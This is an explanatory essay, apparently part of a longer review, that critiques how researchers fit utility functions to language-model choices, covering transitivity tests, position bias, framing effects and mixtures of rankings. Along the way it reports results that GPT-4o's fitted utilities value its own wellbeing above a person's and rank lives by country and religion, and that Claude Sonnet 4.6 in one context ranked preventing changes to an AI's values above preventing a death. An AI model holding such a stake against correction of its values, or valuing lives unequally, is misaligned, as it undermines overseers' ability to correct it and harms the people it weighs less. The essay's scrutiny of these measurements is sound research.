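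To turn the frequencies into utilities, Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from that outcome's own normal distribution, with mean μ and variance σ². On each occasion the language model supposedly picks the outcome with the higher draw. The probability of picking x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

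where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the means are 1.5 and 0.5 and both variances are 0.5, the probability is Φ(1), or about 0.84. Fitting the model means finding the 500 means and 500 variances that best match the observed frequencies. The means are what the paper reports as utilities.

The gap between two fitted utilities depends on how reliably the model picks one outcome over the other. If the model picks one outcome 99 times in 100, the gap is 2.3 times the combined spread (the square root in the formula), whether the outcomes differ by a dollar or by a life. Most people would take $11 over $10 every time, even though the extra dollar matters little to them.

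The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, and the researchers asked about only some of them. They started with a random selection, then added pairs of outcomes that had similar fitted utilities and had not yet come up often. In an online discussion of the paper, its first author gave the number of pairs as 2n log n for n outcomes, which would be roughly 6,000 to 9,000 here, depending on the base of the logarithm.

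Even the smaller number is several times the 1,000 fitted parameters, so the fit could have failed. The researchers also used the utilities to predict choices left out of the fit, and the accuracy rose steadily with the size of the language model. The method also works on newer models. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), all 28 fits, one for each combination of model and type of outcome, had a held-out accuracy above 0.85.

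### Transitivity and completeness

The fitted utilities always form a ranking, so Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles in the choices themselves. They sampled sets of three outcomes and calculated the probability that a model would prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x, or the reverse. For the largest models, this probability was below 1%.

A model that chose at random would produce cycles in 25% of sets of three outcomes. Three outcomes make three pairs, and each pair can go either way, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 equally likely patterns. Six are rankings and two are cycles, one in each direction.

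The cycle rate also depends on how decisive a model is. Suppose a model ranks x above y above z, but picks the higher-ranked outcome only 90% of the time. If its choices are independent, the probability of a cycle is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A small model could have the same ranking as a large one and still show many more cycles because it answers less reliably. So the fall in cycles with scale doesn't show that small models lack a ranking.

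Still, the largest models passed a test of transitivity that they could have failed, since their choices rarely formed cycles. More similar outcomes would have made the test harder. Almost any method of choosing will rank the asteroid below the kayak, and triples with such easy comparisons lower the average rate of cycles. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) compared items of a single kind, such as jokes, in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, and reported cycles that one noisy ranking cannot explain.

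The prompt mostly guarantees completeness because it accepts only "A" or "B". A model that can't compare two outcomes will still appear to have complete preferences if it follows the instruction.

Mazeika and colleagues use decisiveness as a proxy for completeness, and find that larger models choose more confidently and more consistently across versions of the same comparison. The data could have contradicted this finding, but decisiveness is a different property from completeness. An agent that was indifferent between most outcomes would have complete preferences but a low decisiveness score. A program that always picked the outcome whose description comes first in the alphabet would get a perfect score, and would also never produce a cycle.

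One can at least test whether a model will choose between the options it is given. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures this property, completeness, as the probability that the model's answer is one of those options. A low probability would be evidence against completeness, but a high one may only mean that the model follows instructions.

### Always answering "A"

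Language models often favour one label or position. Averaging over both orders removes this from the frequencies, but it also makes quite different behaviours look the same:

| How the model chooses | Picks x when x is A | Picks x when x is B | Average for x |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always answers "A" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Leans towards x | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Leans towards x and towards "A" | 100% | 40% | 70% |

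When choices are averaged over both orders of the options, a model that always answers "A" gets the same utility for every outcome, as if it were indifferent. In their Appendix G, Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is correct, because always giving the same letter is how some models express indifference when they have to choose. They observed that even the best models sometimes do this on pairs where they show no clear preference, with GPT-4o tending to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". The averaging also made the utilities much better at predicting held-out choices.

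When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. When the amount was $10,000, it took the money in both orders, and when it was $1,000, it took the car in both. So a model that tends to answer "A" can still have preferences, which determine its choice when the outcomes differ enough.

This doesn't establish that "always A" expresses indifference. GPT-4o might instead have a constant pull towards "A" that outweighs its weaker preferences, such as a slight preference for the car over $3,000. Averaging would improve the predictions in that case too, since it cancels the bias towards "A" whatever the cause.

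The difference affects the size of the utilities. Suppose a model would pick x 73% of the time if position had no effect, and a strong pull towards "A" changes this to 99% when x is A and 5% when x is B. (These figures assume that the preference and the pull add up on the scale of log odds.) The average is 52%, so the model still appears to prefer x, but only barely.

GPT-4o might also be unable to compare $3,000 with a car. Philosophers distinguish this from indifference by slightly improving one option. If you are indifferent between $3,000 and the car, you should prefer $3,100 to the car, but if you can't compare them, you may still prefer neither. The example jumps from $1,000 to $3,000 to $10,000, so we can't tell from it whether GPT-4o has a single point of indifference or a wide range of amounts for which it always answers "A". Even a wide range could be caused by a constant bias towards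 "A".

### Lotteries and means to ends

If the fitted numbers are utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, they should also predict choices under uncertainty. Mazeika and colleagues added lotteries to the outcomes, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices and compared it with the expected utility calculated from the prizes. The average difference between the two was smaller for models that did better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They found a similar trend for events whose probabilities weren't stated. For example, they compared the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" with the utilities of victories by individual candidates.

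This result could easily have been different. Expected utilities depend on the distances between utilities and not only on their order, as in the mushroom example. The Thurstonian model infers the distances between the utilities of sure outcomes from how reliably the language model chooses between those outcomes, and the fit does not guarantee that these distances will correctly predict choices between lotteries.

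The strength of this result depends on how far apart the prizes' utilities are. If an even-chance lottery has prizes with utilities of 0.4 and 0.6, any model that ranks the lottery somewhere between them will be within 0.1 of its expected utility. With prizes at −2 and 2, the same model could be wrong by almost 2. An average error is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how large it would be for a model that only ranked each lottery somewhere between its prizes.

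The utilities of the lotteries and of their prizes come from the same kind of question, so a misreading of that question could affect both. A model can apply the textbook formula for expected utility when the chances are stated. If they are not, the expected utility depends on the model's credence that each candidate will win, so an error in the credences could hide an error in the utilities. A stronger test would take the credences from another method and include choices like those in the Allais paradox.

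Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value some things as means to others. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting states that lead to a good or a bad end state with different probabilities. If the good end is worth 1 and the bad end 0, a starting state that leads to the good end 70% of the time should be worth 0.7, and one that leads there 20% of the time should be worth 0.2. Larger models' utilities came closer to this pattern. As a control, the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely, and the fit was much worse. So the method would not find this pattern in just any set of utilities.

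### Exchange rates between lives

The paper's most widely repeated results concern how many lives in one country are worth one life in another. To calculate these rates, Mazeika and colleagues made outcomes from different quantities of each good, such as saving 10 or 100 people from a given country. They fitted a utility to each outcome as before, then fitted a curve for each good X:

U_X(N) = a_X × ln(N) + b_X

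N lives in country X are worth M lives in country Y if the two curves give them the same utility. When the slopes are equal (a_X = a_Y = a), this simplifies to

M / N = exp( (b_X − b_Y) / a )

The utilities fitted to GPT-4o's choices imply that it would trade about 10 lives in the United States for 1 in Japan, and about 10 Christian lives for 1 atheist life. They rank lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. They also rank GPT-4o's own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

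The exponential in the formula makes these rates very sensitive to the gap between two countries' curves. If the slope is 1 and one country's curve is 2.3 higher than another's, one life in the first country is worth about 10 lives (e^2.3) in the second. If the gap falls to 1.15, the rate falls to about 3, although the ranking of the countries stays the same.

The data could have contradicted the logarithmic curve, but the curve fitted GPT-4o's utilities very closely, although the researchers left out goods for which it fitted badly. The curve implies that saving 2,000 people instead of 1,000 adds exactly as much utility as saving 2 instead of 1, which would be a strange way to value lives. This is a reason to doubt that the method measures "the value of a life".

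*Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates* reports a rerun on newer models with a similar method. Only one model was roughly egalitarian across race and sex. But the rates also depended on what the groups were called. A commenter pointed out that "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" got very different values, although both terms refer to the same people.

### What the ranking is a ranking of

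Orderly choices need not come from desires. Chawla and colleagues used the same kind of forced choice for both preferences and facts. They asked seven models "Which city has the greater population?" about pairs drawn from 50 American cities. A single ranking was enough to describe the answers of two Gemma models, and very nearly enough for Qwen 3.6 35B. Calling the scores behind such a ranking utilities would imply that these models want cities to be large, although the question was only about population.

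A single ranking therefore shows that a model is using some scale consistently, but not what the scale measures. For the cities, we know what the scale measures because the question names it. *Utility Engineering* asks the model what it would prefer, and the simplest hypothesis is that the answers report the model's preferences. But the model could also be ranking outcomes by how good most people would find them, how cheerful the sentences sound, or which answer its trainers would have rewarded. All of these would put a kayak above an asteroid and $500,000 above $10.

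Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities of different models become more similar as the models become more capable, and they suspect overlapping training data is the cause. The finding also fits rather well with the possibility that every model is estimating a common scale, such as what a typical writer would prefer. Better models should then agree more, just as they should agree more about the populations of cities. Such agreement is less likely if each model has its own goals, although similar training could also produce similar goals.

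A model's choices can also reflect someone else's preferences. To compare political values, the researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to its answers. The utilities for Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those for Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and 0.13 with those for Donald Trump. The utilities fitted to Llama's answers as Trump don't show that Llama wants what Trump wants. When the prompt names no one, the model may be answering for itself or playing the part of a helpful assistant, and the fit would look the same either way.

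One way to separate these hypotheses is to look for cases where they predict different choices, including choices outside the questionnaire. *Do LLMs have desires* argues that desires are defined by their role in motivating behaviour, and that a choice between two options gives a model no opportunity to show this. Mazeika and colleagues compared the utilities with models' free-form answers and trained probes to predict the utilities from internal activations, but neither test alone establishes what the scale measures.

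### News or choices

Soon after the paper appeared, a critic reran some of the experiments with the released code and argued that models may not understand the question as a choice. The prompt asks which state of the world the model would prefer, given two observations, without specifying that picking one option prevents the other. So a model might take it to mean "Which of these would you rather hear?"

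The critic noticed this when GPT-4o-mini was choosing between saving a person from a terminal illness and receiving $30. In that run, it had a 68% chance of picking the money. When asked why, it wrote about how the money would benefit it and did not mention that anyone would die. This answer would be monstrous if the model was deciding what should happen. It is less so if the model was reacting to each option as a piece of news, because people recover from illnesses every day and strangers rarely hand out $30.

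To rule out the news reading, the critic added the cost to each option. In the original wording, one option might be that 600 Christians are saved and the other that 500 Muslims are saved. In the new wording, the first option also states that the 500 Muslims die, and the second that the 600 Christians die. GPT-4o's exchange rates became much more equal:

| | Original wording | With the deaths stated |
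|---|---|---|
| American lives worth one Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives worth one atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The order of the groups stayed the same. Americans still came below the Japanese, and Christians below atheists.

The paper's first author replied that the researchers had deliberately asked about states of the world. The model was supposed to evaluate what each observation implies, relative to some baseline, so options that mention deaths describe different states and can have different utilities. He also said that the researchers had earlier tried adding that the patients "would otherwise die", in case the model was reacting to the quality of healthcare in each country, and that this had made little difference. When he tried to reproduce the $30 result, GPT-4o-mini instead chose to save the person more than 95% of the time. The critic tried again and got probabilities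 that varied from call to call. In the full results, nearly all the sums of money ranked below the lives, as the critic agreed.

The critic answered that a preference between news about two people need not reflect how much their lives are worth. Suppose you hear that someone in the United States has been cured of malaria. You might be glad but also worry about an outbreak, because malaria is so rare there. The same news from Nigeria would not raise that worry, so you could reasonably be happier to hear it without thinking that Nigerian lives are worth more. The first author objected that the actual prompts gave no comparable information, because people everywhere die of terminal illnesses. That objection to the example is fair, and no one has shown that this kind of inference explains GPT-4o's answers.

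But even with this reply, the published exchange rates are poor evidence of what GPT-4o would do if lives depended on its answer. If the two wordings describe the same decision, the change from 6.2 to 1.7 is a large framing effect. If they describe different decisions, the original wording was not about giving up some lives for others, and the paper should not describe GPT-4o as "willing to trade off" ten American lives for one Japanese life.

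The finding that GPT-4o values its own wellbeing highly may have a similar problem. The critic found that GPT-4o-mini put a much higher value on years of healthy life for "you" than for "you" with a note saying it meant an AI assistant. The model apparently did not assume that "you" meant a language model.

The first author also reported that letting models reason before they answer brings the exchange rates much closer to 1. He compared this to the difference between people's quick reactions and their considered judgements, and agreed that a model does not have a single utility function.

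### Changing the task around the question

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities stay stable under changes that should make no difference. They translated the prompts into other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels, reworded the question, and put unrelated software logs before it. In each case, the new utilities were highly correlated with the originals.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, instead varied the task. They asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. Each model could reason briefly before choosing. They used 50 outcomes, few enough to ask about all 1,225 pairs ten times in each order in every context. They fitted a separate set of Thurstonian utilities for each context.

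The overall ranking hardly changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between pairs of contexts. But 60.8% of the outcomes had a significantly different rank in at least one pair. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, preventing changes to an AI's values ranked above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. When it was writing a video script, this was true for two regions, and in the other contexts it was true for none.

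A correlation across all the outcomes mainly reflects large differences, such as that between a nuclear war and a gift of $100, so it can stay very high even when similar outcomes swap ranks. The correlations in the original robustness checks are therefore weak evidence that comparisons between lives in different countries are robust.

Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates, which they define as the ratio of two outcomes' utilities, with "no change" fixed at zero. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. That number probably overstates the effect of context. Comparing the highest of five estimates with the lowest will give a ratio above 1 even if only chance is at work, and a ratio is unstable when the utility in the denominator is close to zero. (It is also a different quantity from the number of lives in the earlier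 exchange rates.)

The changes in rank are better evidence, because the researchers tested them for significance. In another experiment they had the models compare countries on traits such as beauty and democracy. For Llama 3.3 70B, a new context changed the results significantly in 37% of tests, a paraphrase in 10% and a new temperature in 5%.

Such changes don't necessarily mean that a model is incoherent. A writer may sensibly choose different examples for a school essay and a Reddit post, because the audiences differ. If the fitted scale measures what suits the text, it should depend on the text. But in that case, we can't assume that a utility measured without a task still holds when the same model is given one. Trhlik and colleagues found that the version with no task, which earlier studies had treated as neutral, gave more unusual rankings than any other context except Reddit.

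### Allowing a neutral answer

Another way to test the forced choice is to let the model answer that it has no preference. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the countries from the exchange-rate experiment. They used a four-point scale, on which it had to favour one of the two countries, and a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. GPT-4o produced a hierarchy of countries on the four-point scale, as in *Utility Engineering*, but chose "No preference" for every pair on the five-point scale.

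Khan and colleagues infer that models largely construct their preferences in response to the way researchers ask. But simple indifference does not explain the four-point results. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders, so if GPT-4o had no preference and picked at random, or always picked the same position, the scores would have averaged out to equality. Instead, its answers consistently favoured some countries.

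This could be a real but hidden bias. Developers train models to treat people equally, so "No preference" may be the answer GPT-4o has learned to give, while the forced choice brings out a leaning it would otherwise deny. Mazeika and colleagues take a similar view of the gap between the exchange rates and what the model says when asked outright. Or the leaning may be a tie-breaker that affects nothing unless the model has to pick. A Thurstonian fit can't distinguish these explanations, because even a trivial tie-breaker would produce a large difference in utility if the model applied it reliably enough. To distinguish them, one would have to see which countries GPT-4o favours in a task where it could treat them equally without saying so, such as dividing up a budget.

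Allowing neutral answers also makes completeness testable. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave models moral dilemmas with two possible actions and let them answer "Equal" or "Depends" instead of choosing one. It excludes these answers from its ranking of the models' preferences but reports how often they occur. Both results are needed, because a model could answer "Depends" to 90% of the dilemmas and make perfectly consistent choices in the rest. The ranking alone would make that model look coherent, even though it had declined to compare most of the options.

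## Whether choice frequencies can rule out a single ranking

A Thurstonian fit treats every inconsistency in a model's choices as noise around one ranking. Choice frequencies can test this hypothesis because it implies how often each answer should occur, even though a noisy chooser can give any answer on any occasion. If a model ranks x above y and y above z, and usually follows its ranking, it may sometimes pick z over x, but it should not do so 90 times in 100.

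### Four conditions on three options

Write P(x,y) for the probability that an agent picks x over y. Suppose that P(x,y) and P(y,z) are both at least 1/2. Different hypotheses about the agent then put different limits on P(x,z):

| Condition | Requirement | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | P(x,z) ≥ 1/2 | One ranking, and the agent picks the higher option at least half the time |
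| Moderate stochastic transitivity | P(x,z) ≥ the smaller of P(x,y) and P(y,z) | One scale, but some pairs are harder to compare than others |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | P(x,z) ≥ the larger of P(x,y) and P(y,z) | One scale, and only the options' positions on it affect the frequencies |
| Triangle inequality | P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1 | Several rankings, one of which the agent follows without error on each occasion |

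The triangle inequality applies to any three options, even if P(x,y) or P(y,z) is below 1/2. For example, suppose an agent picks x over y 90% of the time and y over z 90% of the time. Each choice goes the other way at most 10% of the time, so at least 80% of the time the agent's current ranking has x above y and y above z, and therefore x above z. This means P(x,z) is at least 0.8.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, illustrate the difference between these conditions with a student who keeps offering his adviser a choice of two meeting places. She picks the alumni centre (A) over the library (B) two thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop (C) two thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two thirds of the time. This looks irrational. But she always picks the nearer place, and she teaches in a different building on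 each of three days:

| Day | Ranking by distance | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A, B, C | yes | yes | no |
| Wednesday | B, C, A | no | yes | yes |
| Friday | C, A, B | yes | no | yes |
| Share of days | | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern in majority votes in 1785. Three voters with these rankings would elect A over B, B over C and C over A, although none of them has circular preferences.

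The adviser violates weak stochastic transitivity but satisfies the triangle inequality, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, the maximum allowed. If the three frequencies were 0.9, the sum would be 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7, and no mixture of rankings could produce them. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three choices in a cycle, so under a mixture the three frequencies can add up to at most 2, but these add up to 2.7. If the agent makes all three choices of the cycle on a share q of occasions and at most two on the rest, the total can reach 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q, so q would have to be at least 0.7.

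An agent can also fail the triangle inequality while satisfying weak stochastic transitivity. Another adviser picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. His majority choices form a ranking, but a mixture of rankings would pick A over C at least 80% of the time. He might have one ranking and make more mistakes with A and C than with the other pairs.

### Cycles in human choices

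In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky reported that some people's choices between gambles form cycles. In his five gambles, the larger prizes came with slightly smaller chances of winning. He proposed that people ignore a small difference in probability and choose the larger prize, but choose the safer gamble when the difference is large enough to notice. Someone who follows that rule prefers each gamble to the next safest one, but prefers the safest gamble to the riskiest.

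Tversky had selected eight of 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to such cycles. When Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed the results, only one of the eight made choices that departed significantly from a mixture of rankings. They then ran a similar experiment on 18 people without screening them, using three sets of five gambles and presenting each pair 20 times. Two of the 54 resulting data sets significantly violated the triangle inequality, and both came from the same person. The test could easily have rejected the mixture more often, since it did so in 76.6% of simulations with choice probabilities drawn at random from outside the permitted range.

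*(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* reports an experiment on moral choices in which all 28 participants' choices were consistent with both a mixture of rankings and a single ranking with noise. A statistical comparison favoured the mixture. This is good evidence that the choices fit a mixture of rankings, but not that people have several rankings.

A good fit to a mixture of rankings does not show that the choices came from rankings. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, imagines someone who goes through all three pairs 100 times. In 66 rounds, this person picks A over B, B over C and C over A. In the other 34, every choice is reversed. Each round is a cycle, but the overall frequencies are all 0.66, which is almost the same as the adviser's and satisfies the triangle inequality. We can tell the two people apart only if we know which choices each made in the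 same round.

Birnbaum therefore recommends analysing whole rounds of choices instead of the choice frequency for each pair. He also questions the assumption that people's repeated choices are independent. For 15 of the 18 participants in the experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues, rounds close together resembled each other more than rounds far apart, as one would expect if their preferences changed gradually.

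Asking a language model each question in a fresh context avoids this problem, but leaves no rounds to analyse. The adviser's choices on a Monday are linked because they all reflect where she is that day. There is no such link between a model's answer about A and B in one context and its answer about B and C in another.

### Language models and Tversky's gambles

In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) gave 20 models Tversky's gambles and two similar sets. They calculated choice probabilities from the logits of the two answers and averaged over both orders, so random sampling could not cause a violation. Each model faced 30 tests, from five sets and six ways of writing the numbers, and failed a test if any of the ten triples of gambles broke the condition.

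The models passed between 9 and 30 of the tests of weak stochastic transitivity. At temperature 1, there were 330 cycles in 6,000 triples, and 222 of these went in the direction Tversky's rule predicts. Cycles that arise by chance in nearly indifferent models should go in either direction about equally often, so this imbalance makes that explanation less likely. But part of the imbalance comes from one model, Qwen 3 30B, which produced 54 of the 222.

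Most models did better on the triangle inequality. The average rose from 25.2 passes out of 30 at temperature 0.2 to 28.1 at temperature 2, though Gemma 3 27B passed only five or six at any temperature. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the rise probably doesn't mean that the models' preferences became more coherent. A higher temperature pushes all the probabilities towards 1/2, and any set of probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3 satisfies the triangle inequality.

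Suppose a model chooses in a cycle with a probability of 0.8 on each pair at temperature 1, which is odds of 4 to 1. Doubling the temperature takes the square root of the odds, giving 2 to 1, or a probability of 2/3. No mixture of rankings can explain the choices at temperature 1, but at temperature 2 the choice frequencies match the adviser's. The majority choice in each pair stays the same, so the model violates weak stochastic transitivity at both temperatures.

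Song and colleagues also let 12 of the models see their ten previous choices, which made them less consistent. The average number of passes fell from 22.7 to 11.1 for weak stochastic transitivity and from 26.4 to 16.7 for the triangle inequality, and it varied widely with the order of the questions. In contrast, seeing previous answers made models more consistent when they estimated the probabilities of several stock returns in one prompt.

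### Several rankings inside one model

Chawla and colleagues argue that a language model's choices often come from several rankings. In their study, seven open-weight models compared the populations of cities and judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the researchers presented every pair in both orders and with four wordings.

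Their test measures violations of strong stochastic transitivity. They ordered the items by how often each one won, then calculated for each triple how far P(x,z) fell below the larger of P(x,y) and P(y,z). To estimate how large this deficit would be by chance, they fitted a curve that predicts the choice between two items from the difference in their overall win rates, and simulated 1,000 data sets from it. The real deficit was significantly larger than in the simulations for nearly every combination of model and task.

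They then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models. They assumed that for each choice the language model draws one of the rankings, each with a fixed probability, and then either follows that ranking's scores or picks at random. The effective number of rankings summarises how evenly the probability is spread. Two equally likely rankings count as 2, while two with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 count as about 1.4.

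| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | Populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

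(For the figures with an asterisk, the fitting procedure did not converge properly.)

The number of rankings a model has depends on the subject. Gemma 4 31B has one ranking for moral dilemmas and about three for jokes, while DeepSeek-R1 is close to the maximum of five for moral dilemmas and has fewer than two for jokes. Having one ranking doesn't show that a model knows the subject. OLMo has one for half-lives and nearly five for the populations of American cities, a much easier subject. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models with partial knowledge of half-lives get confused in several ways, while models without it use one uninformative ranking.

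The mixture of rankings usually predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model, and the improvement was largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives. The researchers removed all the answers about a pair before predicting it, so the extra rankings could not have improved the predictions just by fitting that pair's answers.

### Unequal noise

Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models, including Thurstone's, satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. That is true if the noise has the same distribution for every option, which is how they define the term. But they cite the Thurstonian fit in *Utility Engineering* as an example, and Mazeika and colleagues give each outcome its own variance. Such a model can easily violate the condition. Take three options with these values:

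| Option | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0.1 |
| y | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| z | 0 | 2 |

The choice probabilities are then:

P(x,y) = Φ(0.2 / √0.02) ≈ 0.92

P(y,z) = Φ(0.8 / √4.01) ≈ 0.66

P(x,z) = Φ(1 / √4.01) ≈ 0.69

Strong stochastic transitivity requires P(x,z) to be at least 0.92, so this triple has a deficit of 0.23, even though the means have one fixed ranking. The values of x and y hardly vary, so even a small difference between them decides the choice. The value of z varies so much that it often exceeds both.

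*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) shows that Thurstone's model guarantees only moderate stochastic transitivity, even if the noise is correlated between options. It also describes experiments in which people and animals meet the moderate condition but not the strong one. In one, prison inmates in Michigan had to pick the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which were equal in area. The inmates picked it 85% of the time over the rectangle with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time over the one with a different shape. When they compared the two equal rectangles, they picked each half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would require 85% in both comparisons with the larger rectangle. The inmates were judging a single quantity, but differences in shape made some pairs harder to compare.

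Something similar could explain DeepSeek-R1's answers about cities. Triples that include Denver violate strong stochastic transitivity more than twice as often as the average triple. The mixture accounts for this by including some rankings that put Denver third and one that puts it 41st. But if DeepSeek-R1 is very unsure how large Denver is, its answers about Denver will be noisier, and that alone can produce violations. It would then be misleading to say that the model has several different rankings of all 50 cities.

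The published results also suggest that the test detects something other than several rankings. The next table shows the median amount by which the strong-transitivity deficit exceeded the simulated deficit across the eight combinations of wording and order.

| Model and task | Excess deficit | Effective number of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, moral dilemmas | 0.026 | 3.86 |
| Gemma 4 31B, moral dilemmas | 0.033 | 1.00 |
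| DeepSeek-R1 14B, half-lives | 0.021 | 4.08 |
| OLMo 3 7B, half-lives | 0.077 | 1.00 |

The excess is larger in the two cases where the mixture needs only one ranking. Unequal noise could explain this. So could the curve used for the simulations, since an item's overall win rate is only an approximate guide to its score.

The mixture's better predictions are open to the same doubt, because Chawla and colleagues compared it only with Bradley–Terry models, which assume equal noise. Mixing two rankings that differ only in where they place item z, at the top in one and near the bottom in the other, has much the same effect as giving z a large variance. A fairer comparison would be with a Thurstonian model that has a separate variance for each item. For 50 items, that model would have about 100 parameters, while a mixture of five rankings would have about 250.

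### Cycles and the bias towards one position

Unequal noise cannot explain a true cycle. In a Thurstonian model, x beats y more than half the time only if x has the higher mean, whatever the variances are, and the means cannot form a cycle. (This depends on the shape of the noise. Three dice with the faces 2, 4, 9, then 1, 6, 8, then 3, 5, 7, each face twice, beat one another in a circle with a probability of 5/9, although their averages are equal.)

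Chawla and colleagues report a cycle in GPT-OSS's moral choices. It sacrifices a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly prefers to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. If those majorities are reliable, they count against every Thurstonian model. But 50 items form 19,600 triples, and some with near-even choices will form cycles by chance. It would be more informative to compare the total number of cycles with the number expected from a single ranking with unequal noise. The average deficit can't be used for this comparison because it combines cycles with milder violations like the one in the Thurstonian example.

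Even a reliable cycle may come from the way the experimenter presents the options. To exclude effects of the prompt, Chawla and colleagues repeated their test separately for each wording and order, and the violations remained. However, fixing the order does not remove a bias towards the first option, because in each of these smaller data sets the item that comes earlier in the researchers' list is either always first or always second.

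Suppose a model gives items 1, 2 and 3 on the list scores of 0, 1 and 2 on the scale of log odds, and whichever item comes first gains 1.5. If the item earlier in the list always comes first, the log odds are:

Item 1 against item 2: 0 − 1 + 1.5 = 0.5

Item 2 against item 3: 1 − 2 + 1.5 = 0.5

Item 1 against item 3: 0 − 2 + 1.5 = −0.5

Item 1 beats item 2, item 2 beats item 3, and item 3 beats item 1, each about 62% of the time. The model has a single ranking, which combines with a constant bias to produce this cycle.

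Combining both orders removes this cycle. The main analysis combines them, but it also combines the four wordings, two of which give the model a role, such as professional comedian. A model that ranked jokes one way as a comedian and another way without a role would appear to have two rankings. Averaging over both orders within one wording would avoid both problems.

The letters used to label the items could also affect the choices. According to the published algorithm, the researchers drew two random letters for each pair of items and used them in all of that pair's prompts. If each letter also stayed with the same item when the order changed, a model's preference for certain letters would favour one item in every comparison of that pair. Drawing new letters for each prompt would prevent this.

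### Coherence within each ranking

The mixture model assumes less than a single Bradley–Terry model, but it still assumes coherence, since each component is a list of scores and cannot contain a cycle. The data can show that several rankings predict better than one, or that even several predict badly, as they would if a language model's choices formed a cycle with a frequency of 0.9 on each pair. But a good fit does not show that the language model has several coherent sets of values. The person in Birnbaum's example chose in a cycle every time, and a mixture of three rankings would fit those frequencies almost perfectly. The fit by Chawla and colleagues uses only the number of wins in each pair, so it could not distinguish a person like this from one who switches between three rankings.

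A model with one noisy ranking is also hard to separate from a model with many rankings. Each time a Thurstonian model draws a value for every option, those values rank the options, and the next draw may rank them differently. A Thurstonian model is therefore itself a mixture of rankings, and it always satisfies the triangle inequality. Chawla and colleagues' hypothesis differs in that a few particular rankings recur. They compare a language model to a parliament whose members might have absorbed different values from different authors and annotators. That interpretation is natural for human answers to the moral dilemmas, because the answers come from many people. The largest component of those answers, with 59% of the weight, mostly gives priority to children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, gives priority to doctors and executives. Interpreting a single model's components in the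 same way requires other evidence.

Chawla and colleagues used simulated data to test whether their method can recover the rankings. It worked well for up to four rankings but was less accurate for five, the most it can report, so DeepSeek-R1's 4.89 is better read as "many" than as a count. All the simulated data came from the kind of mixture the method assumes, so the simulations don't show how many rankings it would report for a model with one ranking and unequal noise.

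The researchers acknowledge that the components lack independent validation, and suggest looking for them in models' reasoning or internal activations. Experimenters could also recreate the rounds that Birnbaum analysed by letting a model reason about the dilemmas in general, then copying the conversation and asking about a different pair in each copy. Smolin and Wilder branched conversations in this way to measure beliefs. If the reasoning commits the model to one of its rankings, answers from copies of the same conversation should fit a single ranking much better than answers from different conversations. If cycles are just as common among the copies, then probably either the rankings are an artifact of the statistical fit or the model draws a new one for every answer.

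## Logits and internal probes as measures of belief and preference

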